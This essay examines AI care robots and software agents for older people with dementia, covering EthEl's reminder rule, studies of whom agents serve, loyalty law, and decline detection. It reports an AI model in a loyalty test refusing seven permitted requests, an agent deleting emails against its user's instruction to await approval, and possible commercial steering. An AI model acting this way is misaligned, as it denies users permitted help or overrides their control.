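MedEthEx only gave advice, whereas EthEl acts on the rule. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to develop and for the benefit to be lost. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and lowers the scores for not reminding her. Once the patient has disregarded a reminder, EthEl does the same for notifying and not notifying, and treats notifying as equivalent to trying again.

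The following example is a simplified version, and all its inputs are invented. A woman is due to take a painkiller and a heart drug at 8:00. Her doctor has entered these figures:

| | Greatest harm | Hours to reach it | Greatest benefit | Hours to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Heart drug | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The robot reminds the patient about both medicines at 8:00. She refuses them because she is confused about what they are for, so neither refusal is fully autonomous. On autonomy, challenging her scores −1 and accepting her refusal scores +1, so challenging is 2 points behind. Under the rule, the robot should challenge her if challenging scores better than accepting by at least 1 point on harm or at least 3 points on benefit.

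Suppose the scores change at a steady rate. After *t* hours, the painkiller's benefit score is *t*/4 if the robot reminds her again and −*t*/4 if it does not, a difference of *t*/2. The difference reaches 2 at noon and stops growing, because the whole benefit is gone by then. It never reaches 3, so the robot accepts the refusal.

The harm score for the heart drug also changes by a quarter of a point an hour, since 2 divided by 8 is 0.25. At 10:00, reminding the woman again therefore scores 1 point higher, which is enough for the robot to do it. She refuses a second time, and the robot starts a new count for notifying her doctor.

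| Time | Painkiller: lead on benefit (needs 3) | Heart drug: lead on harm (needs 1) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 | 0 | Reminds her about both |
| 9:00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Waits |
| 10:00 | 1 | 1 | Reminds her about the heart drug |
| 11:00 | 1.5 | 0.5 (new count) | Waits |
| 12:00 | 2 | 1 | Stops reminding her and notifies the doctor |

The heart drug's benefit doesn't affect the timing, because the lead on benefit would not reach 3 until 20:00.

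The painkiller result depends more on whether the doctor calls pain a harm or a lost benefit than on the number she gives it. She treated pain relief as a benefit, but she could just as reasonably have entered untreated pain as a harm of 1 that develops over four hours. The lead on harm would then reach 1 at 10:00, and the robot would handle the painkiller the same way it handled the heart drug.

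The timing also depends on a threshold that no ethicist chose. In the original 18 cases, the two actions always differed by 0, 2 or 4 on harm, so a threshold of 2 would have fitted those cases as well as the program's threshold of 1. With a threshold of 2, the robot would give its second reminder at noon and notify the doctor at 16:00, when the harm had already reached its maximum.

### What the scores leave out

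Anyone can find these problems with pencil and paper, which is an advantage of the Andersons' approach. A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a doctor or relative who thinks EthEl called too soon can find the number that triggered the call and dispute it.

But the rule depends on accurate scores, and none of the doctor's inputs describes why the person refused. MedEthEx could ask its user about this, but EthEl has to get the autonomy score some other way. If it scores every refusal as fully autonomous, notifying scores 3 points lower on autonomy than not notifying, and the robot will never call anyone, even if missing the drug could kill the patient. If it scores every refusal as less than fully autonomous, it will report even a retired pharmacist who stopped a tablet after carefully considering its side effects.

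Both scores also rest on the assumption that the patient is a competent adult, as in the original dilemma. Someone who thinks her tablets are sweets may lack capacity for this decision, in which case a surrogate has to make it. Someone who has heard a false rumour about the tablets may have capacity, and if so she can legally refuse them even if her choice is not fully autonomous by the Andersons' test. EthEl would give both women the same score. Calling a doctor might be sensible in either case, but the doctor may do no more than try to persuade the second woman. The problem would be common, since nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*.

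Notifying someone is also probably not equivalent to trying again. A doctor who tries again talks to the patient herself, while a robot that notifies an overseer tells somebody else what she refused. The Andersons later scored notifying as −2 for autonomy and warning the patient as only −1. Under the MedEthEx rule, a score of −2 would rule out notifying, so the later robot needed a different rule. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, call trying again a minimal violation of autonomy. That is fair for a second attempt but not for a tenth, when the patient may swallow the tablet just to stop the reminders.

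The doctor's figures describe the drug better than they describe the person's life. Suppose a woman skips her water tablet on Thursdays because she does not want to keep leaving choir for the toilet. The doctor's estimate of harm may be accurate, but the robot cannot weigh it against how much choir matters to her. She and the doctor could agree on a later dose for Thursdays, which would be better than any choice of reminders.

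Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, rely on doctors even more. They discuss a man who asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. They think the robot should refuse and call his doctor if she has told it to contact her when he drinks heavily, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or interact with his medicines. Refusing to pour the wine is easier to defend than forcing a tablet on him, much as patients' right to refuse treatment does not let them demand it. Reporting him is harder to defend if he has capacity and never agreed to the arrangement. He should help write the doctor's instructions while he still has capacity.

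EthEl also has no score for whether the overseer is loyal to the patient. Suppose a care-home manager wants a resident to take a sedative because she is less trouble when drowsy. If the manager is the overseer and supplies the figures, the robot will report each refusal to the person the resident most needs protection from. According to the 2015 chapter, designers, not robots, are responsible for what robots do. That seems right about the robot, but here the manager would deserve most of the blame. A designer could at least have the robot send these reports to someone outside the home as well.

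### From EthEl to later care robots

The Andersons put their rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk on tabletops and grasp pill bottles, according to AZoRobotics. In Scientific American in 2010, they called the result a first demonstration. Franz's *EthEl* claims that Nao was the first robot programmed with an ethical principle, though Franz sells the programming software the Andersons used. Michael Anderson told Franz that the Nao work was preliminary to a more general program, GenEth.

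MedEthEx's designers chose its duties and scale before it learned anything. With GenEth, an ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program infers which features matter, how finely to score them and what rule fits the ethicist's answers. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) reports an "Ethical Turing Test" of the program's rules, which compared its answers with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with 123 of its 140 judgements (about 88 per cent). The rules therefore reproduced expert opinion fairly well, but the test does not show whether anyone would be better off with the robot.

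Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) then used the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot. The robot could now also recharge, talk to the person and warn her before notifying anyone, and its duties now included keeping commitments and staying ready for use. They expected ethicists to agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. That may be true of a missed antibiotic, but it seems unlikely when a person's earlier and present wishes conflict. Philosophers who disagree about whether Margo should receive antibiotics would probably also disagree about whether a robot should remind her to take them.

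There seems to be no published trial in which EthEl or GenEth handled refusals by older people who needed real medicines. Later researchers have studied the same problem, also in simulation. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) gives a simulated robot a harder version, in which a resident snoozes one reminder and acknowledges the next, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medicine. One of the robot's options is to remind him again, mentioning his wellbeing and leaving the choice to him.

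Recent trials of real devices have mostly not focused on medicine refusal. A 2025 trial protocol, *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Using a Social Robot in Residential Care*, concerns Tessa, a small talking robot originally designed with and for people with dementia. Care staff choose the content, timing and frequency of its messages in consultation with the person. This is less ambitious than having the robot learn an ethical rule, but it lets the person say in advance which reminders she wants. Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at two Korean day centres, but did not measure medicine refusal. Average cognitive scores rose from 18.1 to 21.9 in the group that spent six weeks on activities with the robot and stayed at 18.2 in the control group.

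Devices that notify someone are already in use or being tested. *Medication adherence in older adults with chronic diseases*, a 2026 review, describes ACHO, a Spanish voice assistant that works without the internet and telephones relatives or carers when someone forgets a dose. Another 2026 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults*, cites a study in which adherence rose by 28 per cent over six months of personalised alerts. Adherence is a reasonable measure when people forget tablets they want to take, but a poor measure of how well a robot handles refusals, because every considered refusal the robot respects counts as a missed dose. A useful trial would record why each patient refused, whom the robot told, and whether the patient later thought it was right to tell them.

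## AI agents for older people and whom they serve

When a person refused a dose, EthEl could notify an overseer. Newer software can pass on far more information to far more people. An agent built on a large language model can pay bills, book appointments and read email, and it can store information from one task for use in the next. If a woman with a failing memory uses one, its records may reveal her decline before her family notices. Her daughter would probably want to know that her mother has paid the same bill twice, but her mother may prefer to keep it to herself.

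The law settles whom a human agent works for. A son with his mother's power of attorney works for her, and must keep following her known expectations after she loses capacity. No such rule covers software, so its designers have to choose whom it serves. Researchers have started asking older people what they would want.

### Whom should the software work for?

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 38 people from low-income areas: 18 healthy adults aged 62 to 90, ten people in the early stages of cognitive decline, and those people's ten caregivers. Each session covered between two and nine of 25 storyboards, short illustrated stories about software that might exist one day. The stories dealt with matters such as money, transport, medication and safety. In one, a woman's software agent goes with her to an appointment, and her son later asks it about the visit.

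In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), participants expected an AI agent to work for the older person at first and then gradually more for the caregivers as the person declined. People with children expected it to end up working for the children, while people without children were more willing to hand control to the agent itself. Healthy participants wanted it to decide as they would, but those in decline wanted it to decide as their caregivers would, partly because they worried about being a burden.

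An older person may sincerely want an AI agent to decide as her caregiver would, even though this is the opposite of substituted judgment. A woman may care more about her daughter's free time than about getting her own way, and if she says so while she has capacity, software that follows her daughter's wishes also follows her own. But the software should do this only if she has said so. If designers made it the default because ten people in a study leaned that way, the software would also follow the wishes of a son who is stealing from his mother. And a mother who is happy for her daughter to choose the groceries has not agreed to let her daughter decide where she lives.

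### An advocate within the family

A year later, much the same team published a similar study, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025), with a rather different result. They interviewed 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a relative who cared for them. In one storyboard, a son tells his mother, Pat, that he is worried because she stopped at a green light. She dismisses it as a single lapse, and the software mentions two others. In another, a man who has wandered off before walks to his front door while his wife is out shopping. The software locks the door and messages her.

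Healthy participants wanted a tool that stayed in the background and did what they told it to. Participants with memory problems wanted a more active one that would speak up for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman thought it should be part of her legal paperwork, like a will, and record how she wanted to live her last days. A healthy participant described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid to object in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought that if software objected instead, the son could be angry with the software.

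Caregivers wanted to control the AI agent because they felt responsible for what happened. Chang and colleagues leave open what the agent should do when the older person wants it to support her but the caregiver wants it to follow the caregiver's instructions.

In the first study, people in decline wanted software that decides as their caregivers would, and in the second they wanted an advocate who might oppose those caregivers. These wishes seem to conflict, but people may have both. For example, a man could be glad to leave the bills to his wife and still want somebody to object if she sells his workshop.

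The evidence, including the 2025 study, is too weak to settle the question. In that study, healthy participants saw stories about healthy characters, while the others saw the same stories about characters with memory impairment. Because the two groups judged different situations, their answers might have differed even if their own health had made no difference. The researchers also grouped participants by how they described themselves. Seven of the 16 in the healthy group reported memory problems on the questionnaire, and only one of the 34 participants had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

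All the participants were well enough to consent, so none could report what it is like to rely on such software with advanced dementia. They were predicting what they would want, and Dresser's doubts about people who write advance directives apply to them too. None of them used a working software agent, and Chang and colleagues accept that people might behave differently with a real one.

In the questionnaire, five of the nine caregivers said they had memory problems themselves. If the software switches from serving a husband to serving his wife as he declines, its designers also need a plan for when she declines.

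### Control over who knows what

When older people talk about autonomy, they often mean control over information as much as control over decisions. A woman of 71 with memory problems worried that the software would "rat you out" if her children asked about her driving. A man of 69 said that if he often made mistakes with money, his children would need to know. Both views are reasonable, and a single "family sharing" setting could not suit both.

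*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025) gives better evidence on this point because it concerns what people already do rather than what they imagine. It reports interviews with ten pairs of older adults in cognitive decline and their informal caregivers. The older adults kept control by giving particular tasks to particular helpers, and they did not tell their adult children about all the help they received. Many had given up some everyday tasks to spare their caregivers, which lowered their own quality of life.

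A woman who lets her neighbour help her wash, and tells her son only about the shopping, has made a choice about her own dignity. Software that coordinates her care by showing everyone the same calendar would end that privacy, even if it never made a decision for anyone. The software should respect her choice unless there is a serious reason not to. It might also make help less of a burden, so that she no longer has to give things up.

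*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides older people's autonomy into four parts: making decisions, pursuing their own goals, controlling the software, and using it responsibly among other people. Studies have examined the first three, but An found none that explicitly addressed the fourth. In the research reviewed, many older people preferred software that waits for them to ask. Some liked reminders to exercise but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to be able to switch off the whole system and oversee what it shared with their doctors.

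One participant in that research wanted software to tell people that she was happy. She is entitled to keep her low moods private, but a doctor treating her for depression could harm her if he relied on a false report. The software can decline to answer his question without lying.

A person can exercise this control only if she sets up the software herself, and often she won't. *Digital technology-based dyadic interventions in patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia*, a review of research on patients and their caregivers, found that the benefit of such software depends on how caregivers first configure and guide it. Most of the studies were small, and none was a large randomised trial. If a son chooses the settings, he may also decide what his mother can keep from him, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision.

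Chang and colleagues think people should adopt a software agent long before they need help, perhaps when their children start school and family life gets complicated. It could learn their habits for decades and take a larger role later. But many of the healthy participants did not want one yet. Some feared that accepting help would make decline more likely, and one woman of 74 said she still checked her bank account almost every day. A couple who adopted one early would also give a company decades of information about their lives.

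Most participants thought that software would have no motives of its own. An 80-year-old woman called it objective, unlike a son who might be trying to take away her freedom. Another participant thought her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to pass her car, might have listened to software sooner because it was "like a stranger". Software doesn't stand to inherit a house, as a relative might, but the company that runs it may earn money from what it recommends.

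### Why software owes nobody loyalty

In law, an agent is a person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard American summary of the law, which describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control. Computer scientists use the word differently. In a textbook definition that the paper also quotes, a rational agent chooses the action expected to score best on its performance measure. That definition does not require the measure to reflect the interests of the person using the software.

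The law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Giving the software a duty of loyalty would achieve nothing, because it is not a legal person and has no money to compensate anyone. Courts are also unlikely to treat the company behind it as the user's agent, because a principal must be able to control an agent's actions directly.

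The 70-year-old woman who wanted software in her legal paperwork therefore could not appoint it under a power of attorney. She could appoint her son and require him to consult the software's records, but he would owe her the duty of loyalty. The software company would owe her only what its contract and consumer law require.

Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon to illustrate the conflict of interest. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", which buys things from other websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this with other features in "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a customer's whole shopping history. Amazon does not tell customers how the software weighs Amazon's products against those of other companies. The brief gives evidence that Amazon has a reason to want the software to favour it, but not that the software does so.

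That reason matters more when the customer is in cognitive decline. The brief warns that software with access to a customer's email, bank account and calendar can infer a decline she has never disclosed. The company can then tell when she is easiest to sell to, for example because she has started to forget what she bought last week.

### A duty of loyalty for the companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make the companies that develop and deploy AI agents fiduciaries of their users. Each company would have four obligations:

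1. Disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence what the software chooses.
2. Prevent the software from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

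The duty would apply only when the software acts on authority that a user has delegated, and only within that authority. It would start in fields that already have such duties, such as health care and finance. According to the brief, private lawsuits would probably not be enough to enforce it, because users rarely see when software has steered them and usually lose little each time. The brief also calls for companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

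These obligations would help most people, but three of the four depend on the user's understanding. According to the paper itself, disclosure works only for consumers with the time, attention and skill to use it. Consent has the same weakness, because a woman who believes she can sell her house and go on sleeping there will press "confirm" when asked whether she is sure. Only the ban on steering protects her whether or not she understands. For the other three to protect her, someone with authority over her property would have to read the disclosures and give consent in her place, and the software would need a way to verify who that person is and what they may decide.

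It is also unclear who the user is. If a son buys the software and tells it what to do for his mother, the company could be fully loyal to its user and still help him read her messages. The proposal deals with conflicts between a company and its customer, but an older woman may be in more danger from a conflict with her son. To protect her from that, the law would have to state that the company owes its duty to her, even when someone else holds the account.

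The brief's recommendation on identity would help with this. Software now usually logs in with credentials its user has shared, so to a bank it looks like the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend that it carry a credential showing whom it is acting for, which company controls it and what it may do. A broker who received an order to transfer out half of a client's savings could then tell whether it came from the client or from software, and whether the software had authority to give it.

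Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. Companies that provide AI agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The bill would also forbid software from benefiting its own side to the user's detriment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop credentials that expire and that users can revoke, but the draft would not require companies to use them. In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft, and its prospects in the Senate were uncertain.

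### Agency law as a design specification

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, also think agency law is useful here, but as a specification for software rather than as law applied to it directly. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask engineers to find technical ways of doing both. The law controls human agents with incentives and penalties, but software needs other controls, some of which may be stronger.

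Their main example is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A bank decides which requests its API accepts. For example, it could let a client's software pay her usual gas and electricity bills but refuse any payment to someone new. Even if the software misinterpreted her instructions or acted on a fraudster's email, it could not use the API to pay someone new. This kind of protection particularly suits a person in decline because it does not depend on her noticing that something has gone wrong.

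Limits on access could also have prevented an accident that the Stanford brief describes. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her software agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. If the agent had only had permission to read her inbox, it could not have deleted anything.

Software that is allowed to spend $200 on groceries can still choose the shop that pays its developer a commission, so limiting its access does not ensure its loyalty to the user. Desai and Riedl found that the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest were missing from current computer science. They want developers to include these duties in value alignment, the training that shapes what a model will and won't do. They also want software to explain itself well enough for users to correct its mistakes and, in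 some cases, prevent them.

They are more optimistic than the Stanford group about existing rules. They think current technical and legal controls, along with steady improvements in alignment, can meet the demands of law and society. This is easier to believe about errors than about commissions. A company loses customers when its software deletes their email, so it has a reason to fix the problem. But it may earn a commission when its software picks a partner's hotel, and most customers will never find out. In those cases, a specification will probably need legal backing.

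A specification based on ordinary agency law would assume a principal who watches her agent and can dismiss him. Engineers designing for older people should instead start from the law on durable powers of attorney, and should send the software's explanations to someone who can check them when the principal no longer can.

### Testing a promise of loyalty

Companies could promise loyalty by contract without waiting for Congress. Greenwood (2026) proposes this in *Loyal Agent Evals*, written for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, along with a way to test whether the software behaves as promised. In April 2026 he surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included duties of loyalty. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers have to protect their clients' confidences. Consumer companies could therefore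 do the same.

He wrote a model contract and a file of permissions, which allowed purchases of up to $200 from approved shops such as Apple and Amazon. He put the duties and permissions into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and gave it 47 scenarios. Another model compared each reply with a description of what a loyal agent should do, and passed 33 of the 40 replies about consumers and all seven about businesses.

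All seven failures were refusals of tasks that the contract allowed. When someone asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with certain shops. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason. In both cases, it applied limits on purchases to requests for information. One of the seven is debatable, because many people would want software to refuse to produce a credit report on a named man at someone else's request.

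The results are weaker evidence of loyalty than they first appear. Only three scenarios tested whether a commission influenced the model's advice. The model passed all three, but in one, a request for the best 65-inch television, it did not clearly disclose its commercial links, as it should have. All 47 replies passed a check on whether the user had a chance to confirm a purchase, but some of those were replies in which the model had refused to buy anything. The model only wrote text and never spent money. Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for his method and says they do not certify any product as loyal.

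An older person who finds websites confusing may have nobody else to ask about a restaurant, so the refusals may be more than a nuisance. Software that turns her down whenever it is unsure treats her as if she could not make everyday decisions, such as where to have lunch.

But the test cannot detect the opposite problem, software that follows instructions too readily. In one successful scenario, a user asked for AirPods from Amazon at $179. The model checked the price against the limit, confirmed that Amazon was an approved shop and asked whether to go ahead. Suppose a woman with dementia makes the same request every Tuesday for two months. Each order is within the limit and she confirms each one, so the software would do equally well every time. She would still have spent more than $1,400 on earphones. Lord Christopher objected to judging decisions one at a time for this reason.

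A good human assistant would notice by the third order and ask her why. She might have forgotten the earlier orders, or she might be buying a pair for each grandchild. Greenwood's contract leaves this to the user, who must give clear instructions, keep the permissions accurate and monitor what the software does. That is fair to a user who can do those things. As she loses the ability, following her instructions is no longer the same as looking after her interests, so the software can meet every term of the contract and still serve her badly.

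### What developers ask of their models

Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish documents on how their models should behave towards users. Anthropic's constitution, released in January 2026, asks its model Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, gives a simpler rule for ordinary requests. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly mention its concern and then respect what the user wants.

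Both approaches are close to Mill's advice about the risky bridge, but they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic's wording allows Claude to put welfare first in unusual cases, much as an English judge may override a person's wishes after considering them. OpenAI's rule is easier to predict but offers less guidance when the user does not understand the warning.

Both companies also let businesses that build on their models restrict what the models do for users. Anthropic adds that a business may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. This rule partly protects a care-home resident whose software takes instructions from the home, but it does not settle whether the software should tell her daughter about a fall she wants to keep private, since her safety and privacy are both basic interests.

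The two documents call for extra care with users who may be children, but these versions set no standard for an adult who is losing the ability to decide. If the woman who thinks she can keep sleeping in her house asks for help selling it, a model that simply respects her wishes will draft the advertisement. A model that puts her wellbeing first may hold back, but it would be judging her capacity from a few typed sentences.

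The software could instead ask her where she plans to live after the sale. A capable seller can answer in a few words and continue with the sale. If she gives the address of the house she is selling, the software has a reason to explain the sale in plainer terms and ask again another morning before it does anything she can't undo.

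## A software agent for a woman with advancing dementia

Ruth, an invented character, is 81 and lives alone in her own house, two hours from her daughter Judith. While she can still decide for herself, she lets a software agent pay her household bills, order her medicines and keep her calendar. Over the next five years she develops dementia, and three decisions come up. She gives more and more money to a new friend, she keeps refusing a blood thinner, and she may have to move to a care home, which she once said she would never do.

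Software cannot hold a power of attorney, so Ruth signs one that names Judith for both money and health care and continues after Ruth loses capacity. Ruth doesn't want Judith looking at her bank account yet, so she tells the software to consult her neighbour Frances, a retired bookkeeper, about money. She also spends an afternoon with Frances recording what matters to her.

For each decision, the software needs:

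- authority that covers the act, from Ruth or from someone entitled to act for her;
- evidence about whether she can make this particular decision now;
- a dated record of her values, in her own words;
- ways to help her decide for herself;
- an estimate of how bad and how likely the harm is, and of what anyone could undo afterwards;
- a named human to consult;
- a log of what it did and why, and a way for Ruth or someone on her side to contest it.

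### Gifts to a new friend

At 83, Ruth meets Martin at choir. She pays his $50 phone bill, and within a year she is giving him $1,500 a month. Her pension covers her bills, and her $90,000 in savings would last five years at that rate.

Ruth gave the software authority to pay household bills. That authority does not cover gifts, so the software may send Martin money only when she tells it to. It should not set up a regular payment just because she has sent the same sum three times.

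The software should ask Ruth how much she has sent and how she would pay for carers if she needed them, because the size of the gifts doesn't show that she lacks capacity. Ruth, who is 83, gets the total nearly right, says that Martin makes her laugh, and says she would sell the house if she had to. She can decide, so the software sends the money.

The woman is 84 and thinks she has given Martin a few hundred dollars. The real total shocks her, but she forgets it by the afternoon. The software can try showing her the total as one large figure each morning before she orders a payment, or suggest a smaller monthly sum. If she still cannot remember the total long enough to weigh it, the software should hold the next payment and call Frances. A hold is easy to reverse, but a payment may not be, because Martin may spend the money the day he gets it.

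The log should include Ruth's exact words and the time of day, so that someone could later argue that she was tired rather than incapable. If she objects to the hold, a person should hear her complaint. Her record from age 81 shows that she told Frances her money was first for staying at home and then for people she was fond of. That supports some gifts to Martin, but not gifts that use up the money for carers.

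Once Ruth can no longer decide for herself, Judith has to decide for her, and what she may do depends on where they live. In England, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets an attorney make only gifts of reasonable value, either on customary occasions to people related to or connected with the donor, or to charities the donor might have been expected to support. Judith could buy Martin a birthday present but would have to stop the monthly payments. According to the official note *Scope of lasting powers of attorney*, the court can authorise larger gifts if they are in Ruth's best interests.

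Under section 114 of the American uniform act, Judith may have to continue some of the gifts if Ruth's power of attorney expressly allows gifts of this size. If the document doesn't mention gifts, she must stop making them.

If Ruth had signed no power of attorney, a Washington court might appoint a guardian. The guardian would generally decide as Ruth would have, unless that would unreasonably harm her. But the Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* requires the guardian to spend any of her money he receives on her current needs and to conserve the rest for her future needs. That would leave little for Martin, even if she is very fond of him.

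Victorian law might go furthest towards allowing the gifts to continue. The state's tribunal did not think that using up a man's estate at $400 a week would cause him serious harm. But he wanted the money for himself, and the decision doesn't settle whether an administrator may give someone's savings to a friend. If Martin were exploiting Ruth, a Victorian guardian would have a duty to protect her from him.

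### Signs of decline in everyday data

The company behind Ruth's software could look for decline without asking her anything. A good reason to want this is that decline often goes undiagnosed. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* cites estimates that about 39.5 per cent of dementia cases in older people are undiagnosed, and that only 8 per cent of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have a formal diagnosis.

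The largest study of payments comes from Lloyds, a British bank. Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, compared 16,742 customers whose loss of financial capacity had been reported to the bank by their attorneys with 50,226 similar customers. They examined 344 indicators over the ten years before the attorney registered. The first difference, ten years before registration, was higher spending on charity, insurance and household bills. Everyday spending fell a year later, followed by spending on travel, hobbies and self-care. Financial errors, such as losing a card or needing a new PIN, increased only two years before registration.

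Rising gifts therefore look like an early sign, but the differences were small. In the last five years, the share of people giving to animal charities was 1.1 percentage points higher in the group that lost capacity. That group also reported about 0.0003 more fraud incidents a month, or roughly one extra report for every 280 years of one person's banking. The largest difference Trendl and colleagues highlight, 29.8 percentage points, was in receiving attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need help with personal care. By the time someone receives it, somebody has usually noticed that they need help.

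The study also relied on what attorneys told the bank, and some of the comparison group may have had undetected dementia. Some differences were present at the start of the ten years, so they may reflect lasting differences between the two groups as well as decline. The researchers compared groups and did not report how often the indicators would be wrong about an individual.

Smaller studies have combined bank records with interviews. *The WALLET Study* examined older people's account statements, asked them about the findings, and concluded that the data did not support simply declaring that people with memory loss lack financial capacity. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Early memory loss and financial capacity A "Real World" Assessment*, describes later work with 150 people, about half with early memory loss, who each provided twelve months of statements. Wild, Marcoe and colleagues (2020), in *Aging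 and Financial Capacity*, enrolled 73 older adults in a year-long feasibility test of online monitoring with alerts for unusual transactions.

Generosity is an ambiguous sign. Fenton, Weissberger and colleagues (2026), in *Brain macrostructure correlates of financial altruism in older adults without dementia*, gave 101 people $10 each and let them send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. Twenty-five sent more than half. Overall, they found no link between giving and the brain regions they had chosen to measure. Among people with household incomes below $100,000, those who gave most had a smaller hippocampus, a region important for memory, than those who gave least. But the researchers looked at income only after their main analysis, and sending $10 to a stranger is a poor model of Ruth's gifts to a friend.

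Studies of speech and phone use report error rates, though in nearly all of them people perform a set task. In *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025) reviewed 54 studies in which people described pictures, retold stories or did similar exercises. Only four of the studies tested people remotely. *A remote digital memory composite to detect cognitive impairment* used memory tests that people took alone on their phones. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques* includes an experiment in which stroke survivors talked to a virtual agent. In *Digital detection of MCI*, Butler, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Apple researchers, tested short phone exercises on 16,234 people and another 556 with diagnosed mild cognitive impairment. *SpeechDETECT* tested one program on a standard set of recordings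 and then on shorter, more varied ones.

The last column below gives the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen impaired person as more likely to be impaired than a randomly chosen unimpaired person. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Study | People | Impaired people it flags | Unimpaired people it clears | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 54 studies | 80% | 77% | 0.78 |
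| *A remote digital memory composite to detect cognitive impairment* | 199 | 82% | 72% | 0.83 |
| Virtual agent, in *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques* | 55 | 75% | 73% | – |
| Butler and colleagues | 16,790 | – | – | 0.72 for one short test, 0.80 for repeated tests |
| *SpeechDETECT* | – | – | – | 0.80 on standard recordings, 0.70 on varied ones |

The speech average is a poor guide to how any particular product will perform. Jafari and colleagues report no variation between the studies they pooled, yet one detected 44 per cent of impaired people and another 89 per cent. Software that listened to Ruth's ordinary conversation would probably do worse than software that set her an exercise, since *SpeechDETECT* did worse on varied recordings. It had to flag 40 per cent of everyone in those recordings to find about 63 per cent of the impaired people.

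### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company has 1,000 older users, of whom 100 are impaired, and its program flags 80 per cent of the impaired users and 10 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not impaired | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The program is right about 890 of the 1,000 users, but only 80 of its 170 alarms (47 per cent) are correct. Most users are healthy, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones.

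A false alarm rate of 10 per cent is also optimistic. If the program cleared only 77 per cent of healthy users, as in the speech review, it would flag 207 of them, and only 28 per cent of its alarms would be right. Frequent checks would add to the false alarms. If the program ran monthly and wrongly flagged a random 10 per cent of healthy users each time, it would flag 72 per cent of them at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same people would tend to set it off again.

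A correct alarm shows only that someone is impaired, and many impaired people can still decide about a gift. If half of the 80 people correctly flagged as impaired can do so, only 40 of the 170 alarms, or 24 per cent, concern someone who can't. In England, whoever says that Ruth lacks capacity must establish it on the balance of probabilities. An alarm that is right 47 per cent of the time would not meet that standard even if every impaired person lacked capacity.

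If an alarm only prompts the software to ask Ruth about her payments, a mistake takes a few minutes of her time and perhaps irritates her. If every alarm froze an account, 90 healthy people would lose control of their money along with the 80 who are impaired. Asking her also gives better evidence than the alarm, because her answers can show whether she knows what she has sent and what she has left. So an alarm is enough reason to start a conversation with her, but not to take a choice away. Since the program misses 20 impaired users, the software should ask about a large or unusual payment even without an alarm.

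### A blood thinner she will not take

Ruth is 85 and has an irregular heartbeat. Her doctor has prescribed a blood thinner to lower her risk of a stroke. The drug also makes bleeding more likely, which matters because she sometimes falls. According to her electronic pill box, she has left the tablet untouched on eleven of the last twenty days.

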